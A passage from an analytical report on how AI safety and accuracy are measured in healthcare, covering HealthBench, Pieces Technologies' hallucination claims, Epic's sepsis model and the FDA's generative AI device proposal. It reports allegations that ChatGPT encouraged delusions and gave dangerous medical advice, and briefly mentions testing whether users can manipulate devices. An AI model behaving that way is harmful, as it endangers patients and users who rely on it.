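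Companies also increasingly rely on marginal risk, the difference between a model's risk and that of a baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that some developers use human performance or an earlier state of the world as the baseline, while others use their own previous model or a competitor's.

If every developer may release a model up to 5% riskier than the riskiest one already on the market, each increase would look small, but 15 increases at that limit would double the risk. European transport regulators avoid this problem by requiring a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art, so the permitted risk can fall over time but not rise.

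Companies have a reason to compare themselves with competitors. If a dangerous ability is already available elsewhere, withholding it may prevent little harm and drive customers away from the more careful company. But the public bears the total risk from all the models. Anthropic now requires approval from its board and from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, when marginal risk plays a major role in a decision. It also promises to admit when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the company adds little to the total. These commitments make its reasoning easier to criticise, but Anthropic still chooses how much risk to accept.

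In a hospital, comparing an AI with the alternative can be the right way to decide whether to use it. A patient may reasonably prefer an imperfect AI summary to a worse one by an exhausted doctor. But the right baseline is the care the patient would otherwise receive, not a rival company's summariser that makes just as many mistakes.

### Usage policies leave the error rate to someone else

The companies' usage policies apply more directly to everyday work in hospitals and schools. OpenAI's policies of October 2025 prohibit tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. They also prohibit customers from automating high-stakes decisions in medicine or education without human review, and ban academic dishonesty. Customers need OpenAI's approval for national security and intelligence work, and may not use its models to develop weapons.

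Anthropic's September 2025 policy requires a qualified professional to review the model's output in areas such as healthcare and academic admissions before it reaches a consumer. The consumer must also be told that AI was involved. The rule covers consumer services, so it may not apply to a summariser that only doctors see. Google's December 2024 policy bans automated decisions that seriously harm people's rights in fields such as healthcare unless a human supervises them. Its examples of these fields do not include education.

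None of these policies or the four frameworks in the table states an acceptable error rate for a hospital or a classroom. Vendors that build medical products on the models sometimes advertise error rates, but these are claims about performance, not limits on use.

Requiring a professional to check a model's output is not enough to make its use safe, because two hospitals can meet that requirement and still miss very different numbers of serious errors. If one hospital's model makes a serious error in one of every 100 summaries, it will make 1,000 in 100,000 summaries, and doctors who catch 90% of them will miss 100. If the other hospital's model makes a serious error once in 10,000 summaries, doctors who catch the same share will miss about one in 100,000 summaries.

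Developers often cannot know what a customer will use a general-purpose model for, which is a good reason for OpenAI not to set a single limit for all its customers. This reason is weaker when a developer itself sells a product for hospitals and knows what doctors will use it for.

### What a HealthBench score means

Developers also write tests of whether their models are fit for a particular kind of work. OpenAI released one of the best known, HealthBench, in May 2025. According to Arora, Wei and colleagues in *HealthBench* (2025), 262 doctors who had practised in 60 countries wrote 48,562 criteria for grading answers in 5,000 conversations about health. The doctors gave each criterion between −10 and 10 points, so a model could lose points for a dangerous statement. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then graded the answers against the criteria.

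This is a much better test than a multiple-choice exam. The doctors could, for example, reward a model for asking a worried parent the right question. OpenAI also published the test so that others could run it. But OpenAI recruited the doctors, designed the test and supplied the grader. The points also reflect value judgements of the kind Douglas described, because somebody had to decide how much worse it is to miss an emergency than to explain something badly.

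OpenAI's o3 model scored 60% at the time of release, compared with 32% for its older GPT-4o. The score is the average share of the available points that a model's answers earned, not the share of its answers that were safe. For example, in a conversation about an unconscious neighbour, a model might be able to earn 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and five each for three other pieces of advice. An answer that gave all the other advice but left out the ambulance would earn 15 points out of 25, or 60%.

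OpenAI also asked o3 each question 16 times and counted only the lowest-scoring answer, which reduced its score by roughly a third. A hospital should give this result more weight than the average score, because a patient may receive only the worst answer.

A HealthBench score can be evidence that one model answers the benchmark's questions better than another, and developers can use it to find what to improve. The score alone would not be enough to show that a model is safe to summarise records on a particular ward. The hospital would have to test the model on its own records, have its own staff check the results, and compare the errors with a limit it had chosen beforehand.

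### A public claim of safety goes to court

In October 2026, eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following a suit by Florida in June. Their central allegation, according to "Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI" (Tech Policy Press, October 2026), is that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. The company also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms.

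OpenAI may defeat these allegations, but they concern a different kind of safety from the one in its *Preparedness Framework*. A chatbot that encouraged a teenager's delusions would not cross a threshold for helping people build biological weapons, so OpenAI could follow its framework and still lose in court.

The suits give some support to the argument that companies face consequences for their mistakes, but those consequences can come late. ChatGPT had been on the market for almost four years when the eight states sued, and a court can award a family compensation or order changes only after the harm has happened. The cases also may not set a threshold for safety, because a judge could decide that OpenAI misled parents without deciding how many dangerous answers in a million would have been acceptable.

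## Vendors' accuracy figures in hospitals, and what outside checks found

Pieces Technologies, a company in Dallas, is one of the vendors that have advertised error rates to hospitals. Its software reads a patient's record and drafts a short summary for doctors and nurses. By 2024 the company was advertising a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. A hallucination is a false or misleading statement that an AI model has generated. Pieces itself decided which hallucinations were severe and counted them.

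### How Pieces counted severe errors

In August 2023, Pieces Technologies (2023) announced that its software had written a million summaries in seven months, with a severe hallucination rate of less than 0.1%, or one in 1,000. The company guaranteed a low rate in its contracts and said it was on track for less than one in a million. A year later, according to Healthcare Dive, it was advertising a severe hallucination rate below one in 100,000 and a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001%. The two limits are equal, so a hospital would have needed the definitions to know how a critical error differed from a severe one. The software may have become a hundred times more accurate in a year, but a hospital couldn't tell that from the advertisements.

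A Pieces spokesperson described the method to Healthcare Dive. The company picked summaries at random, and a second AI system compared them with patients' records and flagged any that might contain a severe hallucination. A doctor then reviewed the flagged summaries, judged how serious the errors were and corrected them. An earlier D Magazine article said the reviewers were a team of Pieces' own doctors.

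This is a sensible way to find errors with little effort, but the doctors never see the errors that the second AI misses. Suppose 20 summaries in a million contain a severe error and the second AI flags eight of them. Pieces would report a rate below one in 100,000, when the true rate was two in 100,000. To find out how many errors the second AI misses, doctors would have to read many summaries that it had passed.

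The rate also depends on whether Pieces divides by summaries or by patients. Its first million summaries covered about 72,000 patients, or roughly 14 summaries each, because the software keeps updating a summary as new information arrives. At one severe error per 100,000 summaries, those million summaries would contain 10 errors, which would affect one patient in 7,200 if each error concerned a different patient. Both rates would be correct, but the rate per patient is more useful to a patient.

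Hallucinations may also be a small share of what goes wrong. Stanford (2026) tested a summariser on a 24-bed hospital unit for 10 weeks from August 2025. Each morning, 11 doctors received AI-written discharge summaries by email, which they could use or ignore. MacKenzie's *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries* reports that feedback on 100 summaries identified omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in only 2%. A vendor that advertised only the hallucination rate would leave out most of the problems. The doctors considered most of the summaries harmless, though one doctor thought one summary could cause moderate harm. Independent reviewers decided that it posed no risk, so the count of serious errors depended on who was grading.

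Pieces compared its error rate with studies reporting serious factual errors in as many as 10% of patients' records. Human error is a reasonable baseline, but this comparison is not quite right, because the software writes its summaries from those same records. If a doctor has recorded the wrong dose, an accurate summary will repeat it, and the patient will face that error as well as any the software adds.

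### What Texas alleged and what Pieces agreed to

Texas attorney general Ken Paxton objected to Pieces' advertised rates under the state's law against deceptive trade practices. In a September 2024 press release, his office said the figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety. At least four major Texas hospitals were sending Pieces their patients' data in real time.

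The announcement gave no corrected rate, so an outsider can't tell whether Texas thought the true rate was one in 90,000 or one in 900. The office did not respond when Healthcare Dive asked how it had investigated. Pieces said it had given an interview and extensive documents about its calculations.

The law firm WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) summarizes the agreement. When Pieces advertises an accuracy figure, it must either disclose what the figure means and how the company calculated it, or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. It must also tell customers about known or reasonably knowable limitations, including the risk that an inaccurate summary could injure a patient, and about misuses that make errors more likely. The agreement imposes no fine and lasts five years, though Pieces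 can ask to end it after one.

Pieces denied any wrongdoing and told The HIPAA Journal that it "believes strongly that it has accurately set forth its hallucination rate" (*Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*). It objected that the agreement concerned only how it reported that rate and did not mention the safety of its products. It added that the industry had no common system for classifying hallucinations in hospital summaries, so Pieces had spent several years building one.

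Pieces can fairly defend writing its own definition on the grounds that there is no common system. The lack of one is also a reason for hospitals not to compare vendors by their advertised rates. Abridge, which sells software that writes notes from recorded consultations, calls an unsupported claim "major" if most clinicians would agree that it would most likely have a negative impact if left uncorrected. A drug error that a pharmacist would probably catch could be major under one vendor's rule and minor under another's.

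The agreement requires Pieces to explain its metric, but Texas did not choose the metric or say how many severe errors a hospital may tolerate. The auditor option is weaker in one respect, because it could leave a hospital with a confirmed figure but no published definition. Pieces must also explain a figure only if it advertises one. A cautious vendor could therefore advertise none, much as California's penalties for breaking a safety framework give developers a reason to promise less. Still, a hospital that knows how Pieces defines "severe" can decide whether it agrees.

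### Checking a claim of one in 100,000

Confirming with 95% confidence that severe errors occur in no more than one summary in 100,000 takes about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries with no severe errors. If the true rate is exactly one in 100,000, each summary has a 99.999% chance of containing no severe error. The chance that *n* summaries all contain none is 0.99999 multiplied by itself *n* times, which falls to 5% when *n* reaches about 300,000. For any rare error, the required number of clean cases is about three divided by the rate.

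If the sample contains one severe error, the requirement rises to about 474,000 summaries. Even a product that meets the claim will often fail. If the true rate were one in 200,000, half the claimed rate, a sample of 300,000 would contain 1.5 severe errors on average and have only a 22% chance of containing none.

People can't do this much checking by hand. In a 2024 study that Clinical Trials Arena covered, a trained clinician took 92 minutes on average to check one AI-written summary. At that speed, 300,000 summaries would take 460,000 hours, or a year's work for 230 people. Pieces' summaries are only about 150 words, but the checker also has to read the record behind them, which can run to thousands of pages. A vendor almost has to use software to find the errors, so the number of errors the software misses matters a great deal.

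Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries by September 2024, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. That was enough for a random sample of 300,000, which would have been less than 6% of the total. At a rate of one severe error in 100,000 summaries, the 5.4 million would contain about 54 severe errors, compared with 5,400 at the 2023 rate of one in 1,000. Doctors would catch some of these errors before they did harm, but a hospital needs a plan for severe errors even at the lower rate.

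If doctors in a pilot at a single hospital check 100 summaries and find no severe errors, they can be 95% confident that the severe error rate is below about 3%. That would rule out a very bad product, but it would not come close to confirming the advertised rate, which is 3,000 times lower.

### How Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model

Hospitals have more experience with an older kind of AI, which predicts illness rather than writing text. Epic Systems sells the electronic records software that more than half of US hospitals use. In 2018 it released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill quickly. The model recalculates the risk every 15 minutes and can alert staff when it passes a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

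Epic developed its sepsis model using more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, Healthcare Innovation reported. Epic gave the model's accuracy as an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

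In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation, a test by people other than the maker on data the maker did not choose. It covered 38,455 hospitalisations at their own hospital from December 2018 to October 2019, about 7% of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, well below Epic's range.

The researchers also assessed the model with alerts set at a score of six or more, which was within Epic's recommended range. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, reports that the model would have missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while sending alerts on 18% of all patients. Only 12% of the patients with alerts went on to have sepsis, so staff would have had to evaluate about eight people to find one case, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert.

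Much of the disagreement with Epic came from the definition of sepsis. Epic trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of Medicare and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and excluded scores produced after a clinician had acted. An alert is of little use once the doctor has started treatment, so the stricter test seems the right one for a hospital. But Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said in Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, and that the two sides defined the onset of sepsis differently.

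Epic replied that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. It said doctors and nurses on a ward could use a higher threshold and get fewer false alarms, and that each health system "needs to set thresholds to balance false negatives against false positives".

Epic was right that hospitals should choose the alert threshold, since only the hospital knows how many alerts its nurses can handle. But the choice of threshold doesn't explain the low AUC, which measures how well the model ranks patients across all thresholds. The model also already missed two-thirds of the cases, and a higher threshold would have made it miss more.

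Both sides cited the 183 patients whom the model identified as having sepsis when they had not received timely antibiotics. The researchers considered this a poor result out of 2,552 patients with sepsis, while Epic emphasised that doctors might otherwise have missed these people. The model raised alerts on 18% of the hospitalisations, which comes to about 6,900, or 38 for each of the 183 patients. Whether the alerts are worthwhile depends on how long each one takes to check and what the nurse would otherwise be doing, neither of which the AUC measures.

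### What changed in the second version

Epic released a new model in 2022. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, Epic had begun work on it in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, so the study cannot have been the only reason. The new version used Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition that did not exist when Epic developed the first model. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* cited documents indicating that the new model would rely less on antibiotic orders and that Epic now recommended training it on each hospital's own data before clinical use.

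*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. This time the outside check largely supported the vendor's claims. Andrew Wong and Singh had also worked on the 2021 study.

| Version and tester | Where | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| First version, Epic | Three health systems | 0.76–0.83 |
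| First version, Michigan team in 2021 | One health system | 0.63 |
| First version, Wong and colleagues | Four health systems | 0.65–0.84 |
| Second version, Epic | Three sites | 0.83–0.86 |
| Second version, Wong and colleagues | Four health systems | 0.82–0.92 |

The new model beat the old one at every site. At Michigan, it could catch 60% of the study's sepsis cases by alerting on nearly a fifth of patients. In 2021 the old model caught a third while alerting on about the same share of patients, although the two studies defined sepsis somewhat differently.

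The 60% figure excludes some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, and left out anyone who met the criteria for sepsis in that time. At Michigan this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. If a hospital counts those patients as missed, the model caught about 42% of all sepsis cases.

False alarms also remained common. When Wong and colleagues set each hospital's threshold to catch 60% of cases, between 74% and 87% of the patients with alerts did not have sepsis. To catch one case that would develop within 12 hours, staff would have to manage or silence 21 to 35 alerts. The study did not measure whether the model saved lives. Because the model was already in use, its alerts may have prompted doctors to order the tests and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis. That would make the model look more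 accurate than it was.

Measured accuracy still depends heavily on what is counted. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found an AUC of 0.86 for the new model when it counted each patient once, and 0.62 when it counted every prediction separately. Under the first method, the model can get credit for one high score during a long stay. The second method is closer to the situation of a nurse who sees a score at night and has to decide whether to wake a doctor.

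As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version. More than 100 organisations were still using the old one four years after the Michigan study, so publishing a bad result evidently does not make hospitals switch quickly.

### AI note-takers and summarisers

Hospitals and clinics also use AI tools that listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. Vendors have published some evaluations of these tools, but these evaluations have the same problem of definitions. Tortus, one of these vendors, ran its own error detector on more than 500,000 real consultations, according to its *MHRA AI Airlock Phase 2 Report*. The report gives the example of a note that lists paracetamol as 500 mg twice a day for a patient who takes it "when needed".

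Tortus' *Hardening The Shell* reports 193,410 hallucinations in more than 150,000 consultations, which were roughly 30% of those it examined. Correction software then removed every unsupported claim from 81% of the affected notes. About 28,000 notes still contained at least one, which the doctors who signed them had to find. Pieces advertises a rate about 30,000 times lower than Tortus' 30%, but this doesn't mean its product is 30,000 times better, because Tortus counted every unsupported statement its detector found, while Pieces counted only those it judged severe. Tortus deserves some credit for publishing a figure that looks bad.

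Doctors who check an AI's work may miss its mistakes. NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York, tried a summariser built into Epic's records software on 100 general medicine admissions. *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that junior doctors changed a smaller share of the AI's text than of summaries written by doctors, even though senior doctors reviewing the summaries found more inaccuracies in the AI's drafts. The likely explanation is automation bias, the tendency to trust polished output from a machine and overlook its mistakes.

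A low rate of edits by clinicians is a common piece of evidence in the vendors' favour. In Pieces' 2023 announcement, the chief medical officer of one Houston hospital cited it as a sign of the product's quality. But if doctors edit less because they check less, the error rate can be high even when the edit rate is low. A hospital would learn more by having someone who did not use the draft compare it with the record.

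### Whether hospitals can do the checking

*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 American Hospital Association survey and found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models, mostly from the company that supplied their electronic records. Of the hospitals using models, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested it for bias. Hospitals were more likely to run these tests if they had high operating margins, belonged to larger systems or built their own models.

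The survey relied on hospitals' own answers, and a "test" could have been anything from a careful study to a brief look at past cases. It also came before most hospitals had AI that writes text. *Activated, Not Audited* (Idem Labs, 2026) reports that about half of US hospitals were using such tools inside their records software by the end of 2025. It estimates that 70% to 80% of AI deployments are features that vendors switch on by default, without a separate purchase. Idem Labs argues for outside evaluation and has an interest in the matter, but if the estimate is even roughly right, many hospitals get AI without the purchase decision that would normally lead someone to ask for a test.

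In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems, technology companies and others. It advises hospitals to put someone in charge of AI, assess tools for risk and bias, monitor their quality in use and report safety problems confidentially. The guidance is voluntary and does not set a maximum error rate, so each hospital still has to decide how many severe errors to accept. Small hospitals might not have staff who could test the tools.

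A serious objection to asking every hospital to test is that it would be wasteful, as it would be if every airline had to certify the 737. If 731 hospitals each study the same sepsis model, they will repeat much of the same work. Rich hospitals will do it well, but poor ones will either skip it or go without a tool that might have helped their patients.

Unlike an aircraft, which flies in much the same way over Ohio and Oregon, the sepsis model performs differently from one hospital to another. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed to send alerts at a score of 14, whereas Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed a score of 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more patients. The first version's performance also varied. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 encounters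 at nine hospitals, in which the model did worse where patients were sicker.

Performance can also change over time at the same hospital. Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that sepsis alerts jumped at 24 hospitals when COVID-19 arrived, even though they had fewer patients. A test before launch would not have predicted this jump.

The reply is convincing for thresholds and alert rates, but a local test of them doesn't have to be large. A hospital with 3,000 admissions a year, 4% of them with sepsis, would see 120 cases. If the model caught 72 of them, the hospital could be 95% confident that the true share was between about 51% and 69%. That estimate is imprecise, but it's enough to reveal a model that misses two-thirds of cases. Public hospitals have managed such studies. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation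 of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, tested the model in two county emergency departments in Houston. They had help from two medical schools, however, and many rural hospitals don't have that kind of help.

The objection is stronger for very rare errors. No ordinary hospital can check 300,000 summaries, and there is little point in each one checking a few hundred to confirm the advertised rate. Hospitals would have to pool their results, using the same definition of a severe error and the same sampling method. Wong and colleagues did something similar for sepsis, where each of the four health systems analysed its own data in the same way and none had to share patients' records. Vendors could reasonably pay for such a study, since they sell to all the hospitals in it, as long as they don't choose the cases or grade the errors.

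## The FDA's proposal for testing generative AI medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can make a vendor prove that a product works before selling it, but only if the product is a medical device. The trade publication MedTech Dive reports that the agency has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, most of which don't generate text or images. On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on how it might test devices that do. The paper's main idea, an exam followed by supervised practice and later re-evaluation, comes from the way doctors qualify. The paper does not propose a passing score.

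### What the FDA can and cannot decide

Under US law, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. A diagnostic product may therefore need the FDA's permission while a general chatbot built on the same language model does not. The agency "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices", according to a passage quoted in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices through FDA review.

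In 2016 Congress removed several kinds of software from the definition of a medical device, including much administrative and record-keeping software. It also excluded software that supports a doctor's decisions, as long as the software doesn't analyse medical images or signals and the doctor can review the basis for its recommendations instead of relying mainly on them. Software that advises patients directly doesn't qualify for this exclusion.

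The FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support in January 2026, and in practice the guidance now exempts more products. The agency used to treat software as a device if it gave a doctor one recommendation rather than a list of options. It now says it does not intend to enforce its device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold. A tool that recommends a single antibiotic and shows the doctor the relevant guideline could therefore reach hospitals without FDA review. The exemption relies on doctors to check the software's recommendations, and the NYU Langone trial suggests they may check an AI's text less carefully than a colleague's.

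Innolitics thinks AI note-takers may not be devices either. The law firm Covington notes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the FDA left open which generative functions count as devices. A hospital that uses AI to write 100,000 summaries a year may therefore get no FDA guidance on how many can be wrong.

Nor does the FDA license doctors. States regulate medical practice, which is how Utah could run its own pilot of AI prescription renewals.

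The law requires "reasonable assurance" that a medical device is safe and effective, a phrase about as open-ended as the "adequate protection" that Congress required from nuclear reactors. Many devices reach the market through the 510(k) process, in which a company shows that its product is at least as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale. The company UpDoc obtained clearance this way in December 2025 for a product that uses a language model under clinicians' supervision. According to Innolitics, the model handles the conversation and the underlying software follows a fixed protocol.

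### Ranking devices on two scales

The FDA would rank each function of a product on two scales. One measures how independently it acts. A function may give information without pointing to an action, direct the user towards one, act under a clinician's supervision or act alone. The other scale measures how serious the consequences would be if somebody relied on a wrong output. Functions that rank higher would need more evidence. Innolitics describes several of the FDA's examples, including these four:

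| Function | How it acts | Consequences of a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advises | Lower |
| Telling someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department | Advises | Higher |
| Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Acts alone | Lower |
| Starting orders for a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke | Acts alone | Higher |

A tool that summarises hospital records, if it counted as a device, would rank low for independence because it only reports what is in the record. It could still rank high for consequences, since a summary that omits a penicillin allergy could kill someone. If the vendor added a recommendation that the patient stop taking a drug, the tool would also rank higher for independence.

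The FDA would look at what a product does in practice, so an instruction would still count as an instruction even if the product added "talk to your doctor." Reviewers would also consider where a realistic conversation might lead, because a chatbot that begins by explaining heartburn may end by telling the user to stay at home. They would count unnecessary trips to the emergency department as harm. Products for patients might rank as higher risk than products for doctors, because patients are less able to check the output.

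In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, objects to that last idea. It contrasts a tool that gathers information for a patient's next appointment with one that tells the patient to change a medication immediately. The FDA's scales already account for this difference in risk. The Chamber's worry about sharp boundaries is more convincing. If a small difference in wording led to much lighter testing, a company could replace "go to the emergency department" with "many people with these symptoms seek urgent care". The Chamber asks for objective criteria and worked examples, which would help reviewers catch this.

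*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the two scales to the standard way of assessing device risk, by the probability and severity of harm. However, independence is only a rough guide to probability. If a supervised tool made a serious error in one of every 100 outputs and clinicians caught 90% of those errors, it would still be ten times as dangerous as a tool that acted alone and made a serious error in one of every 10,000.

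The FDA could reasonably use the scales to decide how much testing to demand, since nobody knows the error rate before the tests. But it hasn't said how much evidence each combination requires, or how the scales relate to its three existing device classes, as Covington notes.

### An exam without a passing score

The FDA reasons that nobody can test a device on every question a user might ask. It would start with benchmarking, which means running the device through many test cases outside the clinic. The discussion paper lists ten things to test, and which of them apply to a device would depend on its use and risk. For example, testers could check whether a device recognises an emergency, whether it adjusts doses for a patient's weight and kidney function, and whether a user can manipulate it into giving advice outside its purpose.

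They could also repeat and reword questions. This matters because, in the Google researchers' test, even the best models did markedly worse when they had to be right every time. The FDA would treat false confidence as a safety failure, but it would also penalise needless refusals, so a device couldn't pass by declining all the difficult questions.

The test would cover the finished product as customers will use it, not just the underlying model. Graders, including AI graders, would have to be independent of both the applicant and the model's developer. Under that rule, Pieces could not rely on its own doctors to count severe hallucinations. A company whose product runs on an OpenAI model could not use OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the grader in HealthBench, to grade the test.

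Good exam results may not carry over to a busy ward, so the FDA would add what it calls clinical confirmation. It lists five methods, in increasing order of rigour:

- running the device on data from past patients
- "shadow deployment", in which the device works on current cases but its outputs stay hidden from the people giving care
- conversations with actors trained to play patients
- having clinicians judge the device's work on real cases
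- a prospective study, which follows patients as they receive care and may assign them to groups at random

Not every device would need a prospective study. A hospital could use shadow deployment to compare a stroke system's orders with its doctors' orders without endangering anyone. But because the doctors would not see the system's orders, the hospital would not learn whether they would stop a bad one.

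The company applying would specify the tests, scoring rules, graders and acceptance criteria in advance, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). This would stop it from choosing criteria to fit its results. The company would still propose its own criteria, which the FDA would accept or reject. Lenz objects that the agency doesn't discuss how companies should derive them, and that this question should arguably come before the methods of testing. The FDA could refuse lax criteria, but unless it publishes its own, two companies might have to meet different standards for the same task.

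The agency also asks how large the clinical studies should be. Confirming a serious error rate below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 cases without a serious error, far more than most clinical studies include.

The comparison with doctors has limits. A few exam questions reveal less about a language model than about a person. Someone who can calculate the dose of one drug can usually do the same for another, but a model may fail a question that looks easier than the ones it passed. A doctor's bad habit also affects only that doctor's patients, whereas a flaw in a widely used product can affect patients in hundreds of hospitals at once. Both differences are reasons to set a higher passing score for the device or to introduce it slowly.

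### Less proof before sale, more checking afterwards

The FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a device before sale if the company monitors it closely afterwards. The company could repeat the benchmarks and compare the results with the thresholds set before sale (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). Independent clinicians could also review samples of real outputs, and software could check for declining performance.

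Innolitics strongly favours this trade-off. It argues that a study before sale tests one version of a product on one group of patients, and can cost enough to bankrupt a company before it earns anything. Innolitics would benefit from easier approvals, but its argument has merit, because some errors are too rare to measure until hospitals have used the product hundreds of thousands of times.

The drawback is that patients face an uncertain risk while the evidence comes in. Suppose an update raises a summariser's rate of serious errors from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. A hospital that produces 100,000 summaries a year has independent doctors check a random 1% of them. In the year after the update, the summariser would make about 100 serious errors. The doctors would expect to find one of them, and would have a 37% chance of finding none. If 50 such hospitals pooled their checks, they would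 expect the number of serious errors found to rise from one every two or three months to about four a month, and would probably notice the change quickly.

Someone also has to act on the results, but many organisations kept using Epic's old sepsis model for years after the Michigan study. Lenz says that the FDA has suggested a similar trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it, and that some of the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers. The trade seems reasonable for a poison ivy adviser, but a company whose system orders stroke treatment should at least have to commit beforehand to an error rate at which it would withdraw the product.

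The company selling a device may also not control the model inside it, so the device may change when the model's developer updates the model. The FDA suggests that developers could voluntarily give it confidential files describing a model's design, the origins of its training data, its known failures in healthcare and their commitments to announce updates. Device companies could then refer to a file with the developer's permission. Filing would not authorise the model for medical use, and each device company would still have to prove that its own product was safe.

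These files could save a lot of repeated work, but the FDA recognises that developers have limited incentive to disclose. Medical device companies may be a small share of a large developer's customers. A contract that fixes the version of the model, or requires notice before it changes, might protect a device company better than a voluntary file.

### How the comparator changes the verdict

The FDA suggests that a device might pass if it performs at least as well as a "reference clinician". Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes passages in which the agency considers using a panel of clinicians, a median clinician, generalists or specialists as the reference. The agency also considers testing the device together with a clinician.

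Results for Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO show how much this choice matters. In a study published in *Science* in October 2026, the system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. "Building Medical Superintelligence" (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reports that MAI-DxO was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while physicians with reference materials were right on 36%. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

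These are the possible verdicts on the emergency cases:

| Comparator | Would MAI-DxO pass? |
|---|---|
| A generalist | Yes, by 33 percentage points |
| A specialist in the relevant field | Unknown, because the study tested generalists |
| A panel of clinicians | Only if the FDA allowed enough disagreement. If the panel was always right, MAI-DxO would disagree with it in 20% of cases |
| A doctor working without AI, compared with one using MAI-DxO | Unknown, because the separate scores don't show what the two would achieve together |
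| No care | Probably on accuracy, though a wrong diagnosis could lead to harmful treatment |

A doctor using MAI-DxO could score above or below the 80% that the system scores alone. If the doctor always recognised the right answer when either the doctor or the system produced it, they would be right in at least 80% of cases, and in 100% if the doctor solved every case that MAI-DxO missed. A doctor who often overruled correct diagnoses would pull the score below 80%, and one who always accepted the system's answer would leave it at 80%.

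Even the same kind of doctor can be harder or easier for AI to outperform, depending on the test conditions. In an earlier version of the research, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Microsoft's researchers did not let physicians use search engines or other references, and the physicians solved only 20% of the hard cases. The two studies may differ in other ways, but doctors are easier to outperform when they can't look anything up. The hard cases also cover many specialties, and in practice a generalist would refer such patients to a specialist. A fair comparison would include the referral and the time it takes.

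A relative standard can also permit a high error rate. If the only requirement were to beat the generalists in this study, a device could pass the emergency test while getting 52% of diagnoses wrong. Such a device might help a patient who would otherwise see one of those generalists, but it would be a poor replacement for a good specialist. About half of clinicians are better than the median one, and their patients could get worse care if a hospital replaced these clinicians with a device that barely passed.

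A device should therefore be compared with the care that a particular patient would otherwise get. A patient at a rural clinic with no doctor at night may get no care until morning, while one at a university hospital may have a specialist nearby. The same device could be worth using in the clinic but not in the hospital, which is a good reason for the FDA to tie its permission to a stated setting.

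Simulated cases can't settle the matter in either setting. Real patients forget symptoms, contradict themselves and get worse while they wait for tests. Doctors can also examine a real patient, so the simulation removes one of their advantages. A diagnostic score also gives a missed heart attack the same weight as a missed sprain. In the FDA's terms, Microsoft has produced an impressive benchmark result, and the next step would be clinical confirmation, perhaps by shadow deployment.

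### What the comments asked for

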